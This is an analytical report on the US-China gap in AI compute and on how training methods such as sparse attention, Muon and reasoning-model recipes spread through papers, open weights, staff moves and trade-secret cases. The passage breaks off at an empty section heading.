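Most national estimates for 2025 and 2026 put the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute between 5 and 9. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that American systems had about 75% of the total performance and Chinese systems 15%, a ratio of 5. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) puts the American advantage at roughly seven times. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organization Forethought, puts it at about nine.

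The definitions behind these figures differ as much as the numbers do, so the figures don't establish that the gap is steadily growing. The supercomputer figures, for instance, cover only the systems that the researchers could identify. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap had not changed much, but expected that it might soon widen because of America's data center construction.

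The larger disagreement is about companies. Parrack gives one leading American laboratory about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, compared with the national ratio of 9. Both ratios can hold only if the Chinese company's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times the American company's share of its own. Pilz and Khan's estimates imply instead that American compute is more concentrated, because their ratio for the top five developers (10) is higher than their national ratio (8).

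Both could be right if compute is unevenly divided among the top Chinese developers. Together the five have about 650,000 B300-equivalents. If one of them had 60% of that, or 390,000, the average American developer would have 3.5 times as much compute as that one and more than twenty times the average of the other four. The five-company average would then understate the compute of the strongest developer, which matters most for catching up with the frontier.

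Spending figures also depend heavily on the choice of companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, or more than twenty times their average. But MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups, much smaller than ByteDance or Alibaba. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* has figures for larger companies. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of $162 billion each. The ratio is about nine, close to Pilz and Khan's, but the match is partly luck. Capital spending includes buildings and chips for cloud customers, and it measures what a company adds in a year rather than what it already has.

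The US-China ratio for new compute can differ greatly from the ratio for existing stocks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all exports of AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip meant for the Chinese market, the figure would be under 4. If the stocks start the year at 8 to 1 and the American stock doubles, the ratio of stocks ends the year at nearly 13 with new supply at 31 to 1, and at a little over 5 with new supply at 4 to 1. Because a single licensing decision can change the ratio this much, an estimate more than a year old is of limited use.

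Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American compute advantage at 10 to 100 times. The lower end agrees with Pilz and Khan. The upper end is hard to reconcile with any count of all chips, but the gap in compute left for research could be that large. If an American developer uses 50% of its compute for research, and a Chinese developer with a tenth as many chips uses only 10% because serving customers takes up the rest, the research gap is 50-fold. Lin's figure is a rough impression, but insiders at a developer short of chips know best how little compute is left after serving customers.

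### Which ratio to use

For the split between chips and methods, these differences matter less than one might expect, because the formula uses the logarithm of R. With methods improving threefold a year and a diffusion lag of six months, the shares are as follows:

| Estimate | What it compares | R | Chip share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack | A leading US laboratory and a Chinese counterpart | 3.5 | 70% |
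| Pilz and Khan | Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6 | 77% |
| Pilz and Khan | Countries, by user | 8 | 79% |
| Parrack | Countries | 9 | 80% |
| Pilz and Khan | Top five developers, by speed | 10 | 81% |
| Pilz and Khan | Countries, by location | 11 | 81% |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Countries, by owner | over 20 | over 84% |
| Lin Junyang | Not defined | 10–100 | 81–89% |

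The choice of ratio matters far more for the size of a chip delivery. A developer needs 3.5 times its present chips to catch up if it is 3.5 times behind, and 20 times as many if it is 20 times behind.

For a single training run, the relevant ratio is between the largest amounts of compute, measured by speed, that each developer can connect and spare. This ratio can be far below 10 because, as RAND notes, frontier training takes only a fraction of a company's compute. If an American developer with 1.37 million B300-equivalents puts a tenth of them into one run, a Chinese developer with 130,000 could nearly match it by stopping all other work. Three months at 40% of rated speed would give the Chinese developer about 10²⁷ operations. In practice, it would have to keep serving customers and testing ideas, and its chips may be of different kinds and in different places. Past runs show how much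 compute developers actually used. For example, Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 differ roughly tenfold. However, the largest runs did not always produce the best models.

Research speed depends on all the compute a company can use for experiments, including rented and smuggled chips. Epoch AI finds that most of AI companies' compute spending goes to experiments, so the formula should use the ratio of experiment compute. Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the ratio of total compute has to serve as a proxy. That ratio is about 10 for an average top-five Chinese developer and perhaps 3.5 to 4 for the best supplied. The true research ratio is higher if the Chinese company uses a larger share of its compute to serve customers. Ten times the compute may not make research ten times faster, because experiments don't all run in parallel.

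A national total is best counted by the user's home country, which gives a ratio of about 8. Memory bandwidth is the better measure for estimating how many copies of a model each country could run. The compute left for running models also depends on how much goes to research. In Parrack's example, the United States has 9 units of compute for China's 1. China puts half its compute into research, and the United States spends the same absolute amount. That leaves 8.5 units against 0.5, so a ratio of 9 in chips becomes 17 in the compute available for running AI.

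## Dating the spread of methods through papers, open weights and reconstruction

The formula still needs a value for the diffusion lag. With a compute ratio of 10 and methods improving threefold a year, chips account for at least 90% of the gap only if new methods reach the restricted developer within 2.8 months. Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the US Army Cyber Institute, thinks methods spread about that fast. Dotterrer argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that competitors now copy AI breakthroughs in months or even weeks, because researchers publish their ideas, companies release open models, and staff move between countries.

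The evidence that methods spread within "weeks" is weaker than the evidence for "months". One of Dotterrer's examples is LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights leaked in March 2023. Within weeks, outsiders had made versions that followed instructions or ran on small computers. But they were adapting a finished model, which takes much less knowledge than training one.

### How to date a lag

The lag for a method is the time between its first use at a leading developer and the earliest model from another developer that uses it successfully. Companies usually keep the date of first use secret, so researchers have to use the date of disclosure instead. Whether a lag counts as short also depends on what was public in the meantime. Five months is slow after a detailed paper with code, but fast after a product launch that gave no details.

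Most of the dates below come from two catalogues. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, with the date and country of each. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) records the attention designs of 59 model releases up to September 2026. Attention lets each token in a model draw on earlier ones. It normally stores data about every earlier token in a cache that grows with the length of the text, and many recent methods try to reduce the resources this takes. *Muon-LoGo* (2026), a later paper on the optimizer Muon, credits the method to a 2024 blog post by Keller Jordan, which came with open code.

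For methods from the United States, the table gives the earliest Chinese adopter, because the formula uses the lag before a restricted developer adopts a method. American companies can adopt methods sooner. For example, some versions of Meta's Llama 2 used grouped-query attention in July 2023, two months after its disclosure, according to Tan and colleagues.

| Method | What it does | Disclosed | Earliest adopter found (for US methods, earliest in China) | Lag (months) |
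|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the order of tokens | China, February 2021 | GPT-J (US), June 2021 | 4 |
| Grouped-query attention | Shares cached data among parallel attention units | US, May 2023 | DeepSeek LLM 67B, November 2023 | 6 |
| FP8 training | Trains with 8-bit numbers | US, October 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 14 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | US and France, April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 |
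| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the cache | DeepSeek, May 2024 | MiniCPM3-4B (China), September 2024 | 4 |
| Muon | Balances the directions in which weights change | US, late 2024 | Moonshot AI's Moonlight, February 2025 | 2–4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Replaces the cache with a memory of fixed size | US, December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Reads only the most relevant earlier tokens | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Zhipu AI's GLM-5, February 2026 | 4–5 |
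| Kimi Delta Attention | Refines Gated DeltaNet | Moonshot AI, October 2025 | Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | 10 |
| Head-wise Muon | Applies Muon to each attention unit separately | Zhipu AI, February 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 |

The median lag is between five and six months. It is eight months for the five methods that went from the United States (or the United States and France) to China, and about five months for the four that passed between Chinese developers. A lag of eight months would give a method factor of about 2.1 at threefold annual progress. Chips would then account for 76% of the gap at a compute ratio of 10.

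The longer lags partly reflect choice. The small model MiniCPM3 used multi-head latent attention four months after DeepSeek described it, Kimi K2 after 14 months and GLM-5 after 21. GLM-5's developer, Zhipu AI, surely understood the paper sooner, but it had a workable alternative in grouped-query attention, and developers rarely change a model's architecture until they train a new base model. The earliest adopter's lag is therefore a better guide to how fast knowledge spreads than the average lag.

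Incomplete records also make lags look longer. In Tan and colleagues' inventory, the first Chinese models with grouped-query attention date from mid-2024, which would make the lag 13 months. But the inventory is a selection and leaves out DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, which already used the method in November 2023, a lag of six months. For DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the inventory could make the lag look too short. It lists the method from December 2025, but DeepSeek had released an experimental version in September. Using the December date would cut the lag to two months.

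For some methods, it isn't clear that the leaders were ahead. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) calls Moonshot AI's report on that model a critical proof that the Muon optimizer works for models with a trillion parameters. If no American company was using Muon at that scale by July 2025, the Chinese developer had no lag on this method. Outsiders can't check, because the leading companies don't disclose which optimizers they use. The table therefore measures how quickly developers take up public knowledge, which is only part of the diffusion lag in the formula.

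Epoch AI points out that even a company that could instantly work out a competitor's new method would have to train a model with it, which might take three months, longer than the 2.8-month threshold. But some methods don't need a new training run. Zhipu AI added DeepSeek Sparse Attention to GLM-5 late in training, and *GLM-5* (2026), its technical report, reports that the main adaptation used 20 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 28.5 trillion tokens in the model's training.

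### What Chinese models borrow

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, shows how much a developer with limited compute could achieve with published methods. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Josephson attributes its efficiency to multi-head latent attention, a mixture-of-experts design and low-precision training. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, developed its own version of mixture-of-experts, and built on American and British research for low-precision training.

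Barnett counted 17 methods behind DeepSeek's V3, five of which DeepSeek had developed itself. All 17 were public by the time V3's report appeared. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so the count probably overstates DeepSeek's share. V3 is good evidence that a Chinese developer could build a strong model without any American company's secrets, at least in 2024.

The leading Chinese models of 2026 share even more of their parts. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 combines two attention methods from DeepSeek with Muon and multi-token prediction. Zhipu found that multi-head latent attention performed worse than grouped-query attention when trained with Muon, and fixed this by applying Muon to each attention head separately. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek then used the same approach. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's September model, cites GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi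 K3 as earlier evidence that the approach works.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that keeps DeepSeek's own mixture-of-experts design but adopts Muon, citing Jordan and Moonshot AI's researchers. It also uses a modified form of hyper-connections, an idea from ByteDance researchers that widens the channel carrying information between layers. For texts of a million tokens, DeepSeek's own new attention methods cut the computation per generated token to 27% of the previous model's.

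Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 27, 2026. The model uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers and a version of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention in the other 24. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, followed on November 4 and replaced the latent attention in those 24 layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, uses two American methods, with three layers of Gated DeltaNet for every layer of grouped-query attention.

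Zhipu AI has tried both routes. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, has 34 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 11 of sparse attention, and GLM-5.4, released on November 23, uses DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention.

Despite this borrowing, the models still differ. Tan and colleagues found that attention designs were becoming more varied, and that the eleven strong open models in their September comparison used many different combinations. The designs are all public, so developers would probably converge on one if it were far more efficient than the rest. A company that hasn't adopted a particular attention method is therefore not necessarily behind. The larger differences between companies may lie in data and reinforcement learning, which architecture tables don't cover.

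### What papers and weights pass on

A good technical report can save a competitor much of the trial and error. The GLM-5 report describes how Zhipu AI introduced sparse attention. The training began with 1,000 warm-up steps, each with 14 sequences of 202,752 tokens, followed by the 20-billion-token adaptation. The report also covers methods that worked badly, so competitors can skip those experiments. In one, Zhipu AI took a smaller model and replaced every second attention layer with one that sees only nearby text. Even after further training, the model's score on a test with 128,000-token inputs fell from 75 to 45.

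The same report is much less useful as a guide to data. It mentions a classifier that finds web pages rich in general knowledge and a 28% increase in unique code tokens. A competitor could learn from this roughly what Zhipu AI was looking for, but could not reassemble the training text.

Open weights let outsiders check some details of a model for themselves, run it, test its behavior and measure what happens inside it. *LongStraw* (2026), which presents a method for training on very long texts, describes the design of GLM-5.2, a later model in the series, based on an inspection of its files. The model has 78 layers, each representing a token with 6,144 numbers. For every token, its sparse attention selects at most 2,048 earlier positions, but only 21 layers make this selection and the other 57 reuse it.

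Open-weight files leave out the training schedule, the data and the failed runs. Two developers could reach similar weights in very different ways, one using much less compute than the other.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) names the model's two main architectural changes, Kimi Delta Attention and a new way for layers to use the outputs of earlier ones. But the company did not disclose the training data or methods at launch, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Moonshot AI said that the architecture, together with better training and data recipes, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model. If that model was Kimi K2, released a year earlier, the gain is in line with estimates for frontier pretraining, which range from two- to threefold a year. The company did not say how much of the gain came from the parts that anyone can now download.

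### How DeepSeek rebuilt reasoning models

Companies can also rebuild a method that its inventor never published. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. It showed a few complete chains of thought as examples but hid the rest from users, and it published no recipe.

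DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. That same month, Moonshot AI published a report on how it built Kimi k1.5, which it called an "o1-level" model. Two Chinese companies had reached the same goal at almost the same time, so a lucky guess by one of them is a poor explanation.

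DeepSeek began with an experiment, R1-Zero, that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model of V3. It rewarded the model for solving mathematics and programming problems, and for separating its reasoning from its final answer. Simple programs compared the model's answers with the correct ones or ran its code against tests. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

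The learning rule was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in early 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer receives an advantage, a measure of how much better it was than the others:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the reward for that answer. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. Developers usually trained a second large network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

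R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples, discarding wrong answers, and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It trained the base model again on all 800,000 and finished with a broader round of reinforcement learning. The paper also reported that neither searching through a tree of possible steps nor scoring each step separately had worked for DeepSeek.

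Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure is speculative. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning stage.

The tenfold difference is therefore mostly a difference between the base models. At six operations per active parameter per token, training V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, most of the estimate for R1. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning worked on a base model trained with perhaps a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's, so a shortage of chips did not keep DeepSeek from using the method. It can't establish whether DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was more efficient than OpenAI's.

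### How academics approached AlphaFold 2

An example from biology suggests that even a good reconstruction can perform much worse than the original. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a competition to predict three-dimensional protein shapes, by a wide margin. DeepMind presented the general approach but had not yet published the details. A small team led from the University of Washington built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and published it on July 15, 2021, about seven months after the competition. DeepMind's full paper came out the same day.

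According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare related protein sequences, that the network went directly from sequences to structures, and that its final part handled rotated shapes consistently. The team did not know the exact architecture, the training objective or the training techniques.

RoseTTAFold's average TM-score on the competition's proteins was 80.3%, and AlphaFold 2's was 90.2%. The TM-score compares the overall shape of a predicted protein with the real one. Epoch AI read these numbers off a chart, so they are approximate. RoseTTAFold's score was 89% of AlphaFold 2's, but its shortfall from a perfect score was about twice as large.

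RoseTTAFold, the academics' model, may have taken less compute than AlphaFold 2, but this is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates 1.4 × 10²¹ operations for RoseTTAFold and about 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. The RoseTTAFold estimate is based on 64 Nvidia V100 chips running for four weeks at 30% of their rated speed, which implies a rated speed of about 30 trillion operations per second per chip. The V100 can do about 125 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic using its special matrix units. If the team used those at the same 30%, RoseTTAFold took nearly 6 × 10²¹ operations, about twice as many as AlphaFold 2.

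### Why a demonstration speeds up copying

Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once someone has run it, others know that it is possible and try harder. A demonstration also helps researchers decide what to work on. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve reasoning, only one works, and each takes a month to test. Finding the one that works by testing them in random order takes 5.5 months on average. If a competitor's product launch rules out all but two, the average falls to 1.5 months.

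Knowing that a competitor has succeeded also helps researchers decide when to persist. A good idea often fails at first because of a programming error or a badly chosen setting. Suppose a team gives an idea a 10% chance of being right, and even a right idea fails on 70% of attempts. After three failures, the team should lower its estimate to about 4%, and it would probably move on. If the team has seen a competitor succeed, it knows that the idea works, so it blames its own implementation and keeps trying.

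A demonstration doesn't reveal a method that has no visible effect, so competitors may not even know there is something to rebuild. Everyone could see that o1 thought before answering, but users can't see that a model's training data was filtered better or that its developer found a more efficient way to recover from chip failures.

### What the dates miss

The table contains only published methods. Barnett's catalogue has the same limitation, because it covers two open model families and leaves out whatever closed developers use privately. A method that has stayed secret for three years has a lag of at least three years but doesn't appear in any list, so the median published lag is probably too low for methods as a whole.

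Disclosure can also come long after first use. In an interview published as *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcaster Shawn Wang said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released the model seven months later, and outsiders learned from a leak that it was a mixture of experts. DeepSeek published its own mixture-of-experts design in January 2024, 10 months after GPT-4's release but 17 months after the end of its training. DeepSeek didn't depend on the leak, since Google researchers had published the basic idea years before, but the example shows how much the choice of starting date can affect the measured lag.

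The starting date matters even more for reasoning models. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. If OpenAI had a working version of the method by then, DeepSeek's lag was 14 months instead of four. At threefold annual progress, the method factor would be 3.6 instead of 1.4. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic took about two weeks after the announcement to rebuild the method. If so, some developers could follow much faster than DeepSeek's release date suggests.

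Using the adopter's release date causes an error in the other direction, because a company has a method working perhaps several months before it releases a model. For a well-documented method, this error could offset much of the leader's head start, but it doesn't correct for methods that nobody outside the leading companies has heard of.

### Less disclosure from the leaders

Those hidden methods probably make up a growing share of all methods. Wang complained in 2024 that outsiders knew less and less about the large companies' work. OpenAI had not even disclosed the size of GPT-4, and Anthropic published research on how to interpret models but nothing on how it built Claude. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic this year suggests the company has not become more open about its methods.

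In Tan and colleagues' inventory, American companies account for 8 of the 26 releases from 2024 and 2025, but only one of the 27 from 2026, Google's Gemma 4. Of those 27, 24 are Chinese. The inventory contains no GPT, Claude or Gemini model from any year, because nobody outside the companies that make them can document their designs. The decline in American releases is only suggestive, since the researchers work at Alibaba and chose the models by hand. For example, they left out the open models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

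Companies can also become more open. In April 2026, Epoch AI observed that Meta was retreating from open models and that Alibaba usually kept its best ones closed. Four months later, Alibaba published the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model. American academics and chip companies still publish useful methods too. Three of the ten methods in the table (grouped-query attention, FP8 training and Gated DeltaNet) came from researchers at Google, Microsoft, Nvidia or American universities. But a restricted developer can't count on the leading laboratories to explain their newest training methods.

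### Copying in both directions

Epoch AI objects that copying doesn't necessarily help the developer with less compute. The leaders can read Chinese papers and inspect Chinese weights too, and they have more chips to apply what they learn. Epoch doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Methods also spread from China to developers elsewhere. Of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue, 24 came at least partly from the United States and six from China. The Chinese ones include rotary position embedding, which Meta used in Llama 3. A more recent example is Kimi Delta Attention, which began as Moonshot AI's refinement of an American method. *Complex KDA* (2026), by researchers with European funding and supercomputer time, extends it further. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) tests an open-source version on Google's AI chips. Google would have little trouble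 trying the method, though this test doesn't show that Gemini uses it.

Epoch AI's argument is sound as an answer to whether a compute-poor developer can overtake the leader. It does not follow that two-way copying leaves the split between chips and methods unchanged. Suppose the leader has ten times the compute and private methods that triple its efficiency. The restricted developer has different private methods worth a factor of 1.5, and all the gains multiply. The results then depend on who copies:

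| Who copies | Leader's method advantage | Total gap | Share due to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 20 | 77% |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| Only the leader | 3 | 30 | 68% |
| Only the restricted developer | 0.67 | 6.7 | 121% |

If both sides copy everything, their methods become equal and the remaining gap comes entirely from a shortage of chips. The leader still has ten times the compute, so Epoch AI is right that the restricted developer hasn't caught up, but enough new chips could close the gap. In the last row, chips account for more than 100% of the gap because the restricted developer's better methods offset part of its shortage.

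The current situation probably lies between the first three rows. Chinese developers publish many of their best methods, while the leading American companies keep most of theirs secret, so the American companies can copy Chinese methods more easily than Chinese developers can copy theirs. Chinese developers could reduce this imbalance by publishing less. But they also learn from one another's papers, often within about five months, and would lose much of that benefit if they all stopped publishing.

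## Staff moves and espionage

The leading American developers now publish few of their training methods, so a restricted developer has to learn the rest in other ways. It can rebuild a method after seeing what it does, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. It can also hire people who have used the method, pick it up in conversation, or steal the documents. These routes leave no publication date, so the evidence on them is much thinner than for papers and open weights, and consists mainly of expert opinion, some pay figures and a few court cases.

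### Why methods travel in people's heads

A company can keep a trained model, which is a very large file, on a few guarded servers, but knowledge of a method is spread across code, documents, slides, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most useful parts never get written down. An engineer who has worked on a large training run knows which warning signs matter, which settings the team tried before it found good ones, and which promising ideas failed. A company that hires this engineer can also ask follow-up questions, which it can't do with a stolen file.

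*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, lists six properties of a method. Four of them, size, access, medium and observability, affect how hard the method is to protect. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect how much it is worth to someone else. According to the study, some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but it doesn't specify which. The table applies the six properties to two kinds of method from the study, and the shelf lives in it are an inference.

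| Property | Meaning | The idea of a reasoning model | A complete training pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much there is to explain or copy | A few sentences | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | How many people need it for their work | Most researchers | Several teams, each with a part |
| Medium | Where the knowledge is | Conversations, documents, the product itself | Code, internal tools, staff experience |
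| Observability | Whether outsiders can detect it | Users can see that the model thinks first | Almost invisible |
| Transferability | How well it works elsewhere | Works on many strong base models | Depends partly on the company's own tools and data |
| Shelf life | How long it gives an advantage | Weeks to months | Possibly years |

OpenAI revealed the idea of a reasoning model by launching one, and competitors followed within months. A training pipeline is much harder to copy, because a departing engineer could describe the general plan but could not memorize the code, and outsiders can't reconstruct the pipeline from the model's answers. But methods across the industry keep getting better, so a team has to keep improving its pipeline in private to keep its advantage. A pipeline that nobody improves for three years probably won't be worth much.

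The spread of small tricks that leave no trace in the finished model is harder to predict. One employee could explain such a trick to a competitor in a few minutes, if the competitor knew to ask, so how long it stays secret depends on who knows it and where they go. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the Transformer's attention mechanism, which is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

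### How experts rate the human routes

The RAND team held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists in AI research, AI safety, and hardware and software security contributed, half of them in person. The team identified 44 routes by which a company could lose a method. Most came from an earlier RAND study of how model weights could be stolen, but six were new, mainly because people can pass on a method by describing it.

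The experts judged how feasible each route was for adversaries at five levels. The lowest is roughly one person with several days and $1,000, and the highest is a top-priority operation by a leading state, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The experts rated human routes, which include recruiting insiders, learning from former employees, and listening to people who talk too freely, as highly feasible at every level.

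This is good evidence that companies can't protect methods with computer security alone, but it doesn't show how much leaks. Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer for each route, and the team converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means most experts thought the route would work, not that it would work often. Learning something from a careless employee is also easier than learning the one method a competitor needs. The workshop took place a year and a half ago, so companies have had time to tighten their rules.

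### Where researchers go

The flow of researchers between the United States and China seems to favor the United States. According to Epoch AI, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch also cites anecdotal evidence that Chinese researchers see the US as the most desirable place to work.

Pay is probably part of the reason. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, with 14 monthly payments a year, or about $100,000 to $200,000 a year at seven yuan to the dollar. At that exchange rate, the American salaries are 1.75 to 3.5 times as high. Prices are lower in China, so the real difference is probably less than twofold, though Epoch AI puts it at around twofold even after adjusting for purchasing power.

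American companies also hire from one another. Eight employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). By June 2026 all 11 of xAI's original co-founders had left, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). Moves like these increase the number of people and companies that know a method, though they don't take it to China.

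A net flow of people toward the United States also doesn't stop knowledge from reaching China. A researcher who moves to a Chinese company brings what they know, even though their former employer still has that knowledge. The diffusion lag therefore depends more on how many people leave for China than on the net flow.

Suppose each person who knows a secret method has a 2% chance per year of joining a Chinese developer. At that rate, 90% would still be elsewhere after five years, which fits the observation that most stay. How soon the first one leaves depends on how many people know the method:

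| People who know the method | Average wait for the first departure | Chance of a departure within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 days | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 1 year | 64% |
| 10 | 5 years | 18% |

The 2% is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out a lot. Some people keep their former employer's secrets, many know only part of a method, and others talk without changing jobs. But the calculation shows how a country can attract far more talent than it loses and still struggle to keep a widely known method secret.

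### What the courts have established

The best-documented case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded them to a personal computer.

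While still at Google, Ding received an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese company, Rongshu, and then founded another, Zhisuan. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) mentions documents that indicated a plan to copy Google's computing platform and upgrade it for China's needs.

The documents Ding took described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but not how to train a model. The chip designs could increase China's compute if a manufacturer there were able to make the chips. The cluster software counts as a method, though parts of it presumably work only with Google's hardware.

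In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

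Ding's conviction proves theft but not that the technology spread, because it leaves open whether any Chinese company used the documents. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. In October the US government accused Zhisuan and four entities in the investment group MiraclePlus of taking part in or supporting significant theft of trade secrets, and imposed sanctions on all five (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The sanctions were an administrative decision, not a court's finding.

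A dispute between two American companies, xAI and OpenAI, is more directly about training methods, but xAI has not proved its allegations. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of acquiring confidential information, including source code, through employees it hired. Federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI file a new version. That version focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, gave while OpenAI was recruiting Li. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted the techniques used for Grok 4 (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

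Lin dismissed the case for good in June. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. OpenAI says Li never worked there and it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI's separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still open in June.

Lin called it routine for companies to ask job candidates about their past work, and her ruling leaves them free to do so. Stempel quotes her concern that a stricter rule could make employers liable whenever they asked. Interviewers can learn a lot from such questions without asking for a secret. A candidate who says their team spent six months on an approach and then dropped it has told them something useful without giving any technical details.

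Court cases overrepresent leaks of bulky material such as cluster software, because copying thousands of pages leaves records that investigators can find. Explaining an idea in conversation usually leaves no record, so leaks of the short, valuable ideas that worry the RAND experts are less likely to reach court. Neither case establishes that a Chinese developer trained a model with a stolen method, but this is only weak evidence that none has done so.

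### Two views of how long secrets last

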